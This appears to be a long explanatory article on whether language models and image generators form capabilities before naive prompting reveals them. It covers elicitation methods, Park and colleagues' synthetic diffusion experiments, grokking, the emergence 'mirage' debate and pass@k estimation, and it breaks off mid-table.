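# Capabilities That Language Models Form Before Ordinary Prompting Reveals Them

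## What does it mean for a language model to have a capability it does not show?

A large language model is a neural network that acquires capabilities as it learns to predict text. A capability is a kind of task, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage, that the model can do under some stated method of getting it to try. Researchers usually check for a capability by naive prompting, which means asking for the task in the ordinary way and scoring the reply. This can miss capabilities, so they also use elicitation, which is any procedure meant to get a model to show a capability it already has. A latent capability is one that some elicitation procedure reveals and naive prompting does not. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that image generators in small synthetic experiments formed capabilities some time before naive prompting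 could bring them out. It is harder to establish whether the same holds for large language models.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same arithmetic word problems to two copies of the language model OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its training. Each copy got 3.5% of them right. Both then went through the same further training, which rewarded correct answers, and the best of four runs brought the earlier copy to 8.5% and the later one to 55%. The later copy may already have had some arithmetic ability that the test did not bring out, but whether it did depends on what happens inside the model and on what counts as having a capability.

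### Training, and what happens inside the model

Given text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. Pretraining is the long first stage, which for OLMo-2-7B covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. Mid-training is a later, much shorter stage on curated, task-heavy data. The part that Mao and colleagues followed covered 50 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the pretraining total. Instruction training usually comes next and trains the model to answer requests. A model that has not yet had instruction training is called a base model. Base models are awkward to test because they may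 well continue a question with another question, as in the lists of questions common on the web.

During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. If they publish these, outsiders can test the model as it was at any of those points. The two copies in the arithmetic example are the OLMo-2 checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, both well within pretraining.

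A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of numbers, for each token position. A final matrix, the readout, turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. It can then generate text by taking the top-scoring token at every step, which is greedy decoding, or by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is sampling. The model may fail to produce an answer even though a hidden state carries the information needed for it, because the readout gives that answer a low score. The right answer may also have a fair probability but never be the top choice, in which case greedy decoding will miss it every time.

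Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples include answers. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, a checker gives each one a reward, and the update makes the rewarded answers more probable. No one has to write out solutions, but if the model never samples a correct answer, there is no correct answer to reward.

### Competence and performance

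Linguists have long faced a version of this problem. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is their knowledge of a language, from their performance, which is how they use it on a given occasion. Fluent speakers sometimes say "swimmed", and they get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses because they run out of working memory. Neither failure shows that they don't know the grammar.

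Developmental psychologists used the distinction between competence and performance to design experiments, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes two cases with opposite results. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. But when experimenters had them watch a puppet show instead of handling objects, they stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Poor motor control had masked what they knew. In the other case, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, since chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, even with that obstacle removed, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence.

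Firestone wanted researchers to treat machines with the same care, though his examples came mostly from image classification. For language models, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) rewords the distinction between performance and competence to avoid relying on "knowledge", a notion that may not apply to machines. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or a well-prepared student panics and fails.

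Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways a language model might fail a test despite having the ability being tested, much as a person might fail through panic. The test may demand something extra. For example, a model asked to reply 1 or 2 to say which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better often does worse than when the experimenter just compares the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The test may also allow too little computation, so that a model fails a problem when it has to answer at once but solves it after writing out intermediate steps. Interference is the case closest to the present question. Nanda and colleagues found that small networks learning modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) had built a general method for it while memorised answers were still holding down their test scores. The scores rose only after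 later training had removed the memorised answers.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) identifies a model's competence with the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance with what it does when prompted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case involving a false-belief test, which checks whether one can follow another person's mistaken belief. A base model cannot reply in the format the test requires, but it shows the ability in the probabilities it gives to the alternative endings.

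The linguist Roni Katzir rejects extending the distinction between competence and performance from people to language models. He argues that the models' behaviour reflects their competence directly, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". The objection has some force, because a speaker may slip for reasons outside the grammar, such as distraction, while a language model under greedy decoding gives essentially the same output every time it receives the same prompt. The obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf list answer this in part, because an experimenter can remove most of them and see what changes. But their definition depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions". If ideal conditions may include a month of extra training, nearly any network is competent at nearly anything, so a claim that a model has a latent capability means little until someone specifies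 the conditions.

### What researchers mean in practice by "latent"

Researchers have defined such hidden capabilities in at least five ways. The least demanding definition is that the model produces the right answer, but rarely. If one sampled answer is correct with probability p, then the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right once in a hundred tries may well score zero under greedy decoding, yet its pass@100 is about 63%. However, a high pass@k can also come from luck, since random guessing on a question with four options has a pass@16 of 99%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) addresses this with two thresholds on p. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable above the higher one, and lucky guesses fall in between.

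A different prompt may also get the answer. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A capability revealed this way is "latent" in the most natural sense, since nothing in the model changes, although the worked examples do give the model some information about the task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the average score over many questions and many prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording.

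Light fine-tuning, on a few examples or of a few parameters, can raise a model's score far faster than teaching the task from scratch would, and many researchers take this as a sign that the capability was already there. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead calls a capability "latent" only if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if it needs explicit training. Neither usage is wrong, but a result stated under one definition does not carry over to the other. Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for the performance a checkpoint can attain under a stated type and amount of further training. This term is more careful because it makes the training part of the claim.

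The remaining two meanings concern hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the correct answer, from a model's hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information in some form. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) tested the same models on grammar and meaning in three ways. Scores were lowest with explicit questions, higher with sentence probabilities, and highest with a measure based on internal states. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model is running and checks whether the output becomes correct. Success shows that the model's own later layers can use the information, whereas a successful probe shows only that an outside classifier can.

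The same checkpoint can count as having a latent capability under one of these meanings and not under another. Mao and colleagues also gave the OLMo-2 checkpoint at 462 billion tokens, the one that barely improved on arithmetic, questions about invented facts, each with four cities to choose from. It scored 3.0%, far below the 25% expected from picking a city at random, which suggests that it was mostly not naming any of the four. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, it reached 97.0% in one run and 97.5% in another, so the capability was latent if a short course of training counts as elicitation. But when coin flips decided the rewards, so that the training carried no information about which answers were correct, the best of eight runs ended at 26.0%, about the level of guessing. If elicitation must not tell the model what is correct, this checkpoint has not been shown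 to have the capability.

### A gap is not yet an order in time

If a finished model fails a task under naive prompting but succeeds with steering, testing it only at the end of training cannot establish that the capability formed before prompting could elicit it. The capability and the model's ability to show it when prompted may have developed together, with prompting always less effective than steering. Or the model may once have done the task when prompted and later stopped, as happens when developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Comparing a small model with a large one does little to settle the order, since they come from separate training runs.

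Showing that a capability precedes its expression requires testing checkpoints from a single training run with both measurements and recording the onset of each, meaning the first checkpoint at which that measurement finds the capability. The image-generator experiments did this, and the onsets fell at roughly 6,000 and 8,000 training steps. Studies of language models often compare only two points in training. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* compared base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that instruction training raised scores on task prompts but hardly changed the internal measure. This is a real ordering, but it covers only the last stretch of training and does not establish when the internal score first rose during pretraining.

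An earlier onset under elicitation than under naive prompting is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a capability counts as present once a score reaches some threshold. If the elicited score is at least as high as the naive score at every checkpoint, it must reach the threshold no later, whatever is happening inside the model. Since people choose elicitation procedures because they raise scores, some lead is close to guaranteed. The size and shape of the lead are more informative, in particular whether the elicited score is already near its ceiling while the naive score is at chance, and whether unrelated elicitation procedures all fail before the same checkpoint and start to work at it. The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely an onset can be dated. In the arithmetic scan of OLMo-2, no checkpoint lies between 462 and 839 billion tokens, so an onset observed at 839 billion could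 have happened anywhere in that interval of 377 billion tokens.

### Rival explanations of a lead

Even when another method reveals a capability much earlier in a training run than naive prompting does, the gap can have more than one cause. The capability may already have worked but naive prompting failed to trigger it, as the word "hidden" implies. If so, a procedure that adds no information about the task should be enough to bring out nearly full performance.

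The model may also have only part of the capability, with a score too coarse to register it. If a word problem takes ten steps and earns no credit for partial answers, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve the whole problem about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, the chance rises to about 35%. Steady improvement on the steps then looks like no progress followed by a jump. A more sensitive measurement detects the progress earlier, but it detects a partial capability, not a complete one that the right prompt would reveal. The matched arithmetic scores could be read this way, because Mao and colleagues matched only the greedy answers. If the later checkpoint put more probability on correct answers that greedy decoding never chose, reinforcement learning had more correct answers to reward from the start.

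The test itself may also have taught the task. Supervised fine-tuning supplies answers, and so does training a probe, which is why Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether a successful probe has found structure in the model or "just learned the task". Rewards for correct answers provide the same information more slowly. Part of the climb to 55% may therefore be arithmetic that the later checkpoint learned during the 500 steps of extra training, from a better starting point than the earlier checkpoint had. The usual check is to run the same procedure on a network that cannot already have the capability, such as one with random parameters or a checkpoint from the start of pretraining. If the procedure works just as well there, the capability came from the procedure.

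## What did the synthetic-task experiments find?

The clearest demonstration of hidden capabilities comes from small image generators, because researchers can make all of their training data. Park and colleagues drew every training picture with a program, so they knew exactly which combinations of colour and size a model had seen and could test it on a combination it had not seen. A training run took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so they could repeat it from different random starting parameters and test many checkpoints of each run. Few people can afford to do this with a large language model.

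Their models were diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A conditioning vector, a short list of numbers describing the wanted image, guided this process in place of a text prompt. For a small blue circle, the vector gave the amounts of red, green and blue and a number for size.

### Sudden success with nothing hidden

The same group had already used this kind of experiment to study how models combine what they have learned. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave each object a shape, a colour and a size, with two possible values each, making eight kinds of object. They trained models on a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property, then asked for images of the other four. To score the results, they trained classifiers to judge the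 shape, colour and size of the object in each image, and multiplied the probabilities the classifiers gave to the three correct values.

The models learned the training objects first, then the new objects one change away from a training object, and last the small blue triangle, which was two changes away. By about the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but almost everything was red, the majority colour. Blue appeared in the new objects one change away around the 20th epoch and in the small blue triangle around the 40th, when the triangle's score rose sharply.

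As with the ten-step word problem, much of that jump comes from multiplying the scores. If a model gets shape and size right 90% of the time and colour 10% of the time, the three scores average 63%, but their product is 8%. Okawa and colleagues found that an additive score for the small blue triangle rose smoothly while the multiplicative one rose abruptly. They considered the smooth curve the misleading one, because an image with the wrong colour is the wrong image. They also calculated how sharp the rise should be in an idealised case. If a task needs n separate abilities, and the model has a chance p of acquiring each one at every time step, then the probability that it has all of them after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p at 1%, the model has a 63% chance of having acquired a given ability after 100 steps, but only a 16% chance of having all four abilities that a task needs. After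 300 steps, those chances are 95% and 82%.

Nothing in this account is hidden. The model could not yet control colour well, and everything that depended on colour had to wait.

In the same experiments, further training did not always give the model a missing capability. In one training set, one value in the conditioning vector appeared only with small triangles, and the model then drew small triangles instead of small circles for two other prompts that contained the value. When Okawa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an additional kind of object, it still made the mistake, and some of the fine-tuning overwrote what it had learned before.

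### Learning as a path through concept space

To watch the separate abilities form, Park and colleagues plotted each model's progress in what they call concept space, where each axis is a concept, such as colour or size, and each point is a combination of values. At any checkpoint, a researcher can ask the model for a small blue circle, use classifiers to judge how blue and how small the results are, and plot the corresponding point, so that the points trace a path over a training run.

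In the main experiments, the models trained on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and were tested on small blue circles. Park and colleagues say a model has the capability to alter a concept if, for any kind of object it saw in training, it can produce the kind that differs only in that concept. This definition does not mention prompts, so a model can have the capability even if it produces small blue circles only when someone changes its internal vectors.

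Models learn some concepts faster than others. For each concept, Park and colleagues define a concept signal, σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|, where G is the program that turns a list of concept values z into an image. The signal measures how much the image changes when that concept changes a little. Diffusion models are trained to reduce error in the image, so learning a concept that changes many pixels a lot reduces the error more. The researchers raised the colour signal by making the red and blue more vivid, and the size signal by widening the gap between large and small. In both cases the models learned the concept sooner, needing fewer training steps to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen circle.

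When one signal is much stronger than the other, the models go through a stage that Park and colleagues call concept memorization, in which a request for the unseen object produces something close to a training object. For example, a request for a small blue circle produces small red ones if size has the stronger signal, and large blue ones if colour does. The model's path in concept space first heads towards the corner for that training object, then turns sharply towards the correct one. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy curve shows when this turn happens.

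Park and colleagues reproduced these paths with a simple equation in which the model moves toward a target. The target starts at the wrong corner, and at a chosen time an S-shaped curve shifts it to the correct one. The simulated paths look much like the real ones, but the equation already contains the switch, so the match is not independent evidence that the models switch. That evidence comes from trying to elicit the unseen circle at checkpoints around the turn.

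### Three ways of asking for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points, in a setting where models learned colour later than size. At intervals during training, they tried three ways of getting each model to produce small blue circles.

The first was naive prompting, with the ordinary conditioning vector for small and blue. Some runs reached about 100% accuracy after around 8,000 training steps, and others failed.

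The second was overprompting, which means asking for a more extreme blue than any in the training data. If the training blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in amounts of red, green and blue, Park and colleagues tried five shades from that one up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) and reported the best result. The third was linear latent intervention, a form of steering. A small network called the embedding module converts the conditioning vector into an internal vector h, which the image-drawing part of the model uses. Park and colleagues replaced h with h + α·h_blue − β·h_large, which adds some of the component for "blue" and removes some of the one for "large". They tried four values each for the strengths α and β.

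Both alternatives produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, including the runs in which naive prompting failed. Neither did so before the turn in the path. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that amplifies the effect of a prompt on a diffusion model, also helped only after the turn. Park and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired the capability at the turn but that ordinary prompts could not yet elicit it.

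None of these tests changed the models' parameters, so they did not teach the models the task. However, the lead of 2,000 steps is less informative than it looks, because the list of shades for overprompting starts with the ordinary blue, so its best score could hardly fall below the naive one. The two methods also overlap, since the latent intervention gets its "blue" direction by passing the most extreme of those shades, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), through the embedding module. Their agreement on an onset is therefore less striking than it would be if they had nothing in common. The paper also reports no tests of statistical significance, on the grounds that most of its conclusions are qualitative.

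Later work by the group shows how the early success could also come from a capability that was only partly formed. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the image generator with a much simpler network whose training they could analyse mathematically. The network learns to copy its input, a list of numbers with one entry per concept. It trains on inputs in which only one concept is strong, and the test input combines them all. In a two-layer linear version, the weight that carries each concept from input to output starts near zero and grows exponentially at first. Concepts with a stronger signal or more varied examples grow sooner. Cross-connections between concepts also grow at first, then shrink as the main weights become large. Together these changes bend the network's path in concept space, much like the paths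 of the image generators. When Yang and colleagues trained diffusion models on circles again, they found the same bend, along with a test error that fell, rose and fell again.

In this simple network, the turn towards the right answer comes when the weight for the slower concept starts to grow, well before it reaches its final value of 1. When the weight is 0.25, an ordinary request for blue yields a quarter of the right amount, but a request four times as strong yields all of it. Park and colleagues' most extreme shade raises the gap between the blue and red channels from 0.2 to 0.9, a factor of 4.5. Exaggeration on that scale would make a linear network look competent while its weight was still below a quarter. Because the weight grows exponentially, the exaggerated request would start to work quite abruptly, some fixed time before the ordinary one. Real diffusion models are not linear,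 so this does not show that Park and colleagues' models had only partial control of colour. But an early, abrupt onset under overprompting could reflect either partial learning or a finished capability that ordinary prompts cannot reach.

### Where the delay lies

Park and colleagues suspected that the embedding module was keeping ordinary prompts from using a capability that was already finished. They tested this by patching, which here meant copying the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints of the same run. In some runs, the earlier models could then draw small blue circles when prompted in the ordinary way, from about the same step at which overprompting and latent intervention started to work. In other runs, the patch did not help. Where it worked, the drawing part of the network must have been ready well before the embedding module, and the remaining training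 went into connecting the two, though Park and colleagues say only that the two parts "might" separate in this way in some runs.

Patching suits this question better than overprompting because it leaves the request unchanged, so its mixed results are a weakness in the account. Evidence from a harder setting also suggests that better handling of the prompt isn't always enough. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) gave a model an encoder that already kept the concepts in the prompt apart, and tested it on unseen combinations in scenes with several objects. Accuracy improved only marginally, and longer training did not help. The paper attributes the failures partly to the diffusion model's own limited ability to bind and recombine concepts.

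Some models seem never to acquire the combination at all. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on rendered scenes of simple objects and tested whether they could generate scenes with more objects than they had seen in training. In the models that succeeded, each part of the image depended on only a few nearby pixels and a few parts of the prompt. The models that failed lacked this structure, and when Bradley enforced it in one of them, that model succeeded.

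### Faces and incomplete prompts

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as gender, smiling and wearing a hat. In one version, the unseen combination was a woman with a hat. After 2 million training steps, naive prompting still produced something close to women without hats. Latent interventions did produce women with hats, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. The gap between the two methods persisted, and the experiment leaves open whether ordinary prompts would ever have caught up. In the other version, the unseen combination was a smiling woman. The learning path turned, as it had with the circles, but the models had not fully learned to produce smiling women after 2 million steps.

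Real captions often leave out details. For example, a model may rarely see the word "red" in captions about strawberries. To imitate this, Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and masked the word "red" in some of the prompts for red triangles. They tested the models by asking for a blue triangle. The more prompts they masked, the longer the models took to learn, and the more the triangles shifted from blue through purple to red. When they masked all of them, the models produced only red triangles, presumably because they had learned redness as part of the concept of a triangle.

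With half of the prompts masked, naive prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, whereas overprompting reached 100% after about 1,000. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), by a separate group, reports a similar weakness. Models given full information about each training image generalised evenly to unseen combinations, but some combinations failed when the researchers dropped labels at random or made them coarser. This supports the part of the account that attributes failures to the link between prompts and concepts, although the study did not test whether the ability to produce the failed combinations was hidden or absent.

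### Hypothesis 1 and the contrast with grokking

Park and colleagues use these results to describe two phases of learning. In the first, a model acquires a hidden capability, which interventions on its internal vectors can bring out. In the second, it learns to produce the same result from ordinary input. Their Hypothesis 1 extends this beyond circles. It states that "Generative models possess hidden capabilities that are learned suddenly and consistently during training", but that naive prompting may fail to elicit them. In their discussion, they also propose that learning a concept is a well-controlled phase transition, an abrupt change that happens at much the same point whatever the model's starting parameters. But the delay before ordinary prompts work can be arbitrarily long.

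The delay resembles grokking, in which a network quite suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly long after memorising its training examples, as the modular-addition networks described earlier did. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a small one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, when it rose to nearly 100%.

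They examined the trained network's weights and found that it turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and reads off the sum from the resulting angle. It does this at five frequencies, which they used to define two progress measures that track the method as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only those five frequencies, so it falls as the general method takes shape. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the network can use everything except those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

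The two measures divide training into phases. For the first 1,400 epochs or so, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, the general method formed while the ordinary test score hardly moved. The training algorithm's constant pressure towards smaller weights then removed the memorised answers, and the test score jumped. As in the image generators, the capability was there well before the test showed it, but here it had built up gradually. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues therefore could not have used theirs to predict when the jump would come, and the same limit applies to language models.

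Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking in two ways. They tested the model on an unseen combination, whereas grokking experiments usually test new examples of the same kind as the training data. They also found that the capability appeared suddenly "even at the level of latent representations", whereas research on grokking finds gradual progress inside the network.

Their second distinction is the weaker one, because they didn't measure the representations as Nanda and colleagues did. They changed internal vectors and scored the finished images with a classifier. A classifier can switch from labelling an image red to labelling it blue while the quantities behind the image change smoothly, as the weights in Yang and colleagues' network do. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the group's work as evidence that new capabilities coincide with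 abrupt changes in the path of a model's parameters. But the paths in concept space track what the generated images look like, so they are little evidence of how the parameters moved.

Later studies of small transformers mostly find gradual internal change. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) tracked attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, during a long stretch when the error hardly fell. Attention moved steadily towards the pattern the task required before the error dropped suddenly. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), by Park, who was also first author of the image experiments, trained transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. A probe could recover the cities' coordinates from the hidden states slightly before the models' accuracy improved on questions about angles,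 which Park likened to grokking's hidden progress. The internal map stayed essentially fixed after the first 15% or so of training, while accuracy kept rising. So a representation can settle long before a model makes full use of it.

### What the synthetic result predicts for language models

Park and colleagues acknowledged that they studied simple, independent concepts, while real ones often form hierarchies or describe relations between things. They also noted that they assumed the models represent concepts as directions in a vector space, and that most of their evidence is synthetic. Okawa and colleagues had compared such experiments to research on mice, which suggests hypotheses about human medicine without settling them. The only large models in Park and colleagues' paper are image models, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion, where overprompting improved unusual combinations.

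They did not explicitly state what their hypothesis implies for a language model. The predictions below are inferences from their results, each with an observation that would count against it.

- Within a single training run, some other elicitation method succeeds at an earlier checkpoint than naive prompting, and by a clear margin. It would count against this if the lead disappeared once naive prompting had as many attempts and as much tuning as the other method.
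- Unrelated elicitation methods have about the same onset. If a better prompt, steering and light fine-tuning started to work at widely separated checkpoints, they would probably be detecting different things, or adding different amounts of help.
- Before that shared onset, no method works. A small gain from elicitation at early checkpoints that grows steadily at later ones would point to partial learning.
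- The elicited score rises suddenly, and its onset varies less between training runs than the naive onset does. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) already casts some doubt on this, since it found that the onset in language models depends on their starting parameters.
- The delay lies in turning the prompt into the right internal representation. Copying the components that process the prompt from a late checkpoint into an earlier one should then make naive prompting work, unless the obstacle is at the other end, in the readout.

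Testing these on language models is harder than it was with circles. Nobody can be sure that trillions of tokens of web text lack a given combination, so a correct answer may come from memory. Language also has no adjustable quantity like the amount of blue, so it is less obvious what an exaggerated prompt would be.

Varying the strength of the added steering vector could help distinguish a finished capability from a partial one. If the model has only partly learned the task, stronger steering should keep moving the onset earlier until it disrupts the output, as it would in Yang and colleagues' linear network. If the capability instead forms at a definite moment, the onset should stop moving once steering is strong enough. Park and colleagues reported only the best of their five shades for overprompting, so their published curves for that method cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities.

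## Do finer measurements show progress while accuracy stays flat?

The least intrusive way to look for a capability that ordinary tests miss is to measure the model's output more finely. Benchmarks usually report the percentage of answers that are right, so a model can improve a good deal before its score changes. Researchers can instead measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, or sample thousands of answers to each question and count the rare correct ones. Neither method can teach the model the task, because neither changes its parameters or adds anything to the prompt. But both measures can improve even when the model still cannot connect the questions with their answers.

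### Exact match and the "mirage" argument

Under exact-match scoring, a ten-token answer is much like the ten-step word problem described earlier. If a model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right only 0.1% of the time. On a test of 100 such questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten, and a model with lower per-token accuracy would score zero even more often. The exact-match score therefore stays near zero while per-token accuracy climbs to 50%, and rises noticeably only after that.

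A well-known objection to emergence rests on this kind of arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the sudden jumps to nonlinear or discontinuous scores, not to any fundamental change in the larger models. The jumps disappeared when they rescored four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, with a smoother measure. Mengzhou Xia and colleagues reported supporting evidence, also in 2023, that models gave steadily more probability to the correct option as they grew on almost all BIG-Bench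 tasks.

If this explanation holds, the model has only partly learned the capability during the flat stretch before a jump. The ten-token example shows only that a coarse score could make steady progress look like a jump. Whether that happened in a real model depends on what the smoother score measured.

### A threshold that survives smoother scores

Du and colleagues trained their own models to investigate this. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in the training text, so it falls as the model predicts better. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical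 probability of about 11% for the correct token.

Checkpoints with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from history to law; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Before that, accuracy on MMLU stayed around 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them scored close to guessing on the same four benchmarks.

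To test whether the accuracy score had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that can change by small amounts. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also started to rise only after the loss fell below a threshold. The second, the Brier score used in the mirage paper, improved before the threshold. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability that the model gave to each option and its true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

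A model can make that early improvement without using the questions at all, even though it looks like the gradual progress that the mirage argument predicts. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. If it learns to give every option 25% instead, its score on each question becomes 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. This halves its Brier score, but the model is no better at identifying the right answer. Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the guessing level for this reason, and their models did no better than that until the loss reached the threshold.

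Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to the result from Xia and colleagues. A model may give more probability to the correct option simply because it has become better at predicting similar text, in which case the wrong options would also become more probable. Xia and colleagues had observed that the probabilities of correct and wrong options rose together during pretraining and separated only towards the end. Du and colleagues also re-examined the four BIG-Bench tasks in the mirage paper. Assuming that the paper had divided each Brier score by the number of options, they calculated that guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25, which only the largest model beat.

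A finer score is therefore good evidence of early progress only if it can't improve until the model starts to connect questions with their answers. By that standard, the MMLU and C-Eval results favour a real threshold. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so small errors can't multiply across tokens. The case is weaker for mathematics, because a GSM8K problem takes several steps and Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match. The ten-token argument could still explain the threshold there.

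Another possibility is that the models could already work out some MMLU answers but could not yet match them to letters. Results on RACE, one of the other eight benchmarks, count against this. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, with worked examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires broad knowledge while RACE supplies an article containing the answers.

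Even if the threshold is real, a capability that appears at a loss of 2.2 could have formed there, or formed earlier and only become accessible there. The probability of the correct letter can't settle this, because it is still measured with ordinary prompts. Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. They test for absence with ordinary prompts, so a hidden ability would count as absent. They do compare the threshold to grokking, and speculate that a model may already have picked up some patterns, such as addition, while it still predicts the training text poorly overall.

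Averaging over many training runs can also produce a smooth curve even if every run has a sudden jump, because the jumps can happen at different times. The 2026 study of sparse attention patterns found that the time of onset depends on a model's starting parameters.

### Estimating the chance of a rare success

For a question with four options, researchers can read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model. A mathematics problem is harder because a model can write a correct solution in a vast number of ways, and its chance of success is the combined probability of all of them. Researchers can't add these up directly, so they estimate the chance by sampling many answers to each problem and counting the correct ones. They then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, averaged over the benchmark.

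The obvious way to estimate pass@k for a problem is to put the observed success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, but on average that gives too low a figure. The standard method instead asks what fraction of all possible sets of k samples contain at least one correct answer. If s of n samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four samples, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three include the correct one, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 44%.

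The number of samples limits how small a success rate a researcher can detect. If a model solves a problem only once in 10n tries on average, n samples will all be wrong about 90% of the time, and the problem will appear unsolvable. A single success can also have a large effect on the estimate. When exactly one of n samples is correct, the formula for pass@k reduces to k/n, so one correct answer in 16,384 samples gives an estimated pass@10,000 of 61% for that problem. If another 16,384 samples bring no further success, the estimate falls to 31%.

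Large values of k can make a tiny success rate look like mastery. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 2,000 tries, so that p is 0.0005. The model has about a 5% chance of at least one success in 100 samples and a 99% chance in 10,000. Now suppose the answer is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and a second model ignores the question and picks one of these numbers at random. It does better at every k:

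| | p | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem once in 2,000 tries | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| Blind guess among 1,000 numbers | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

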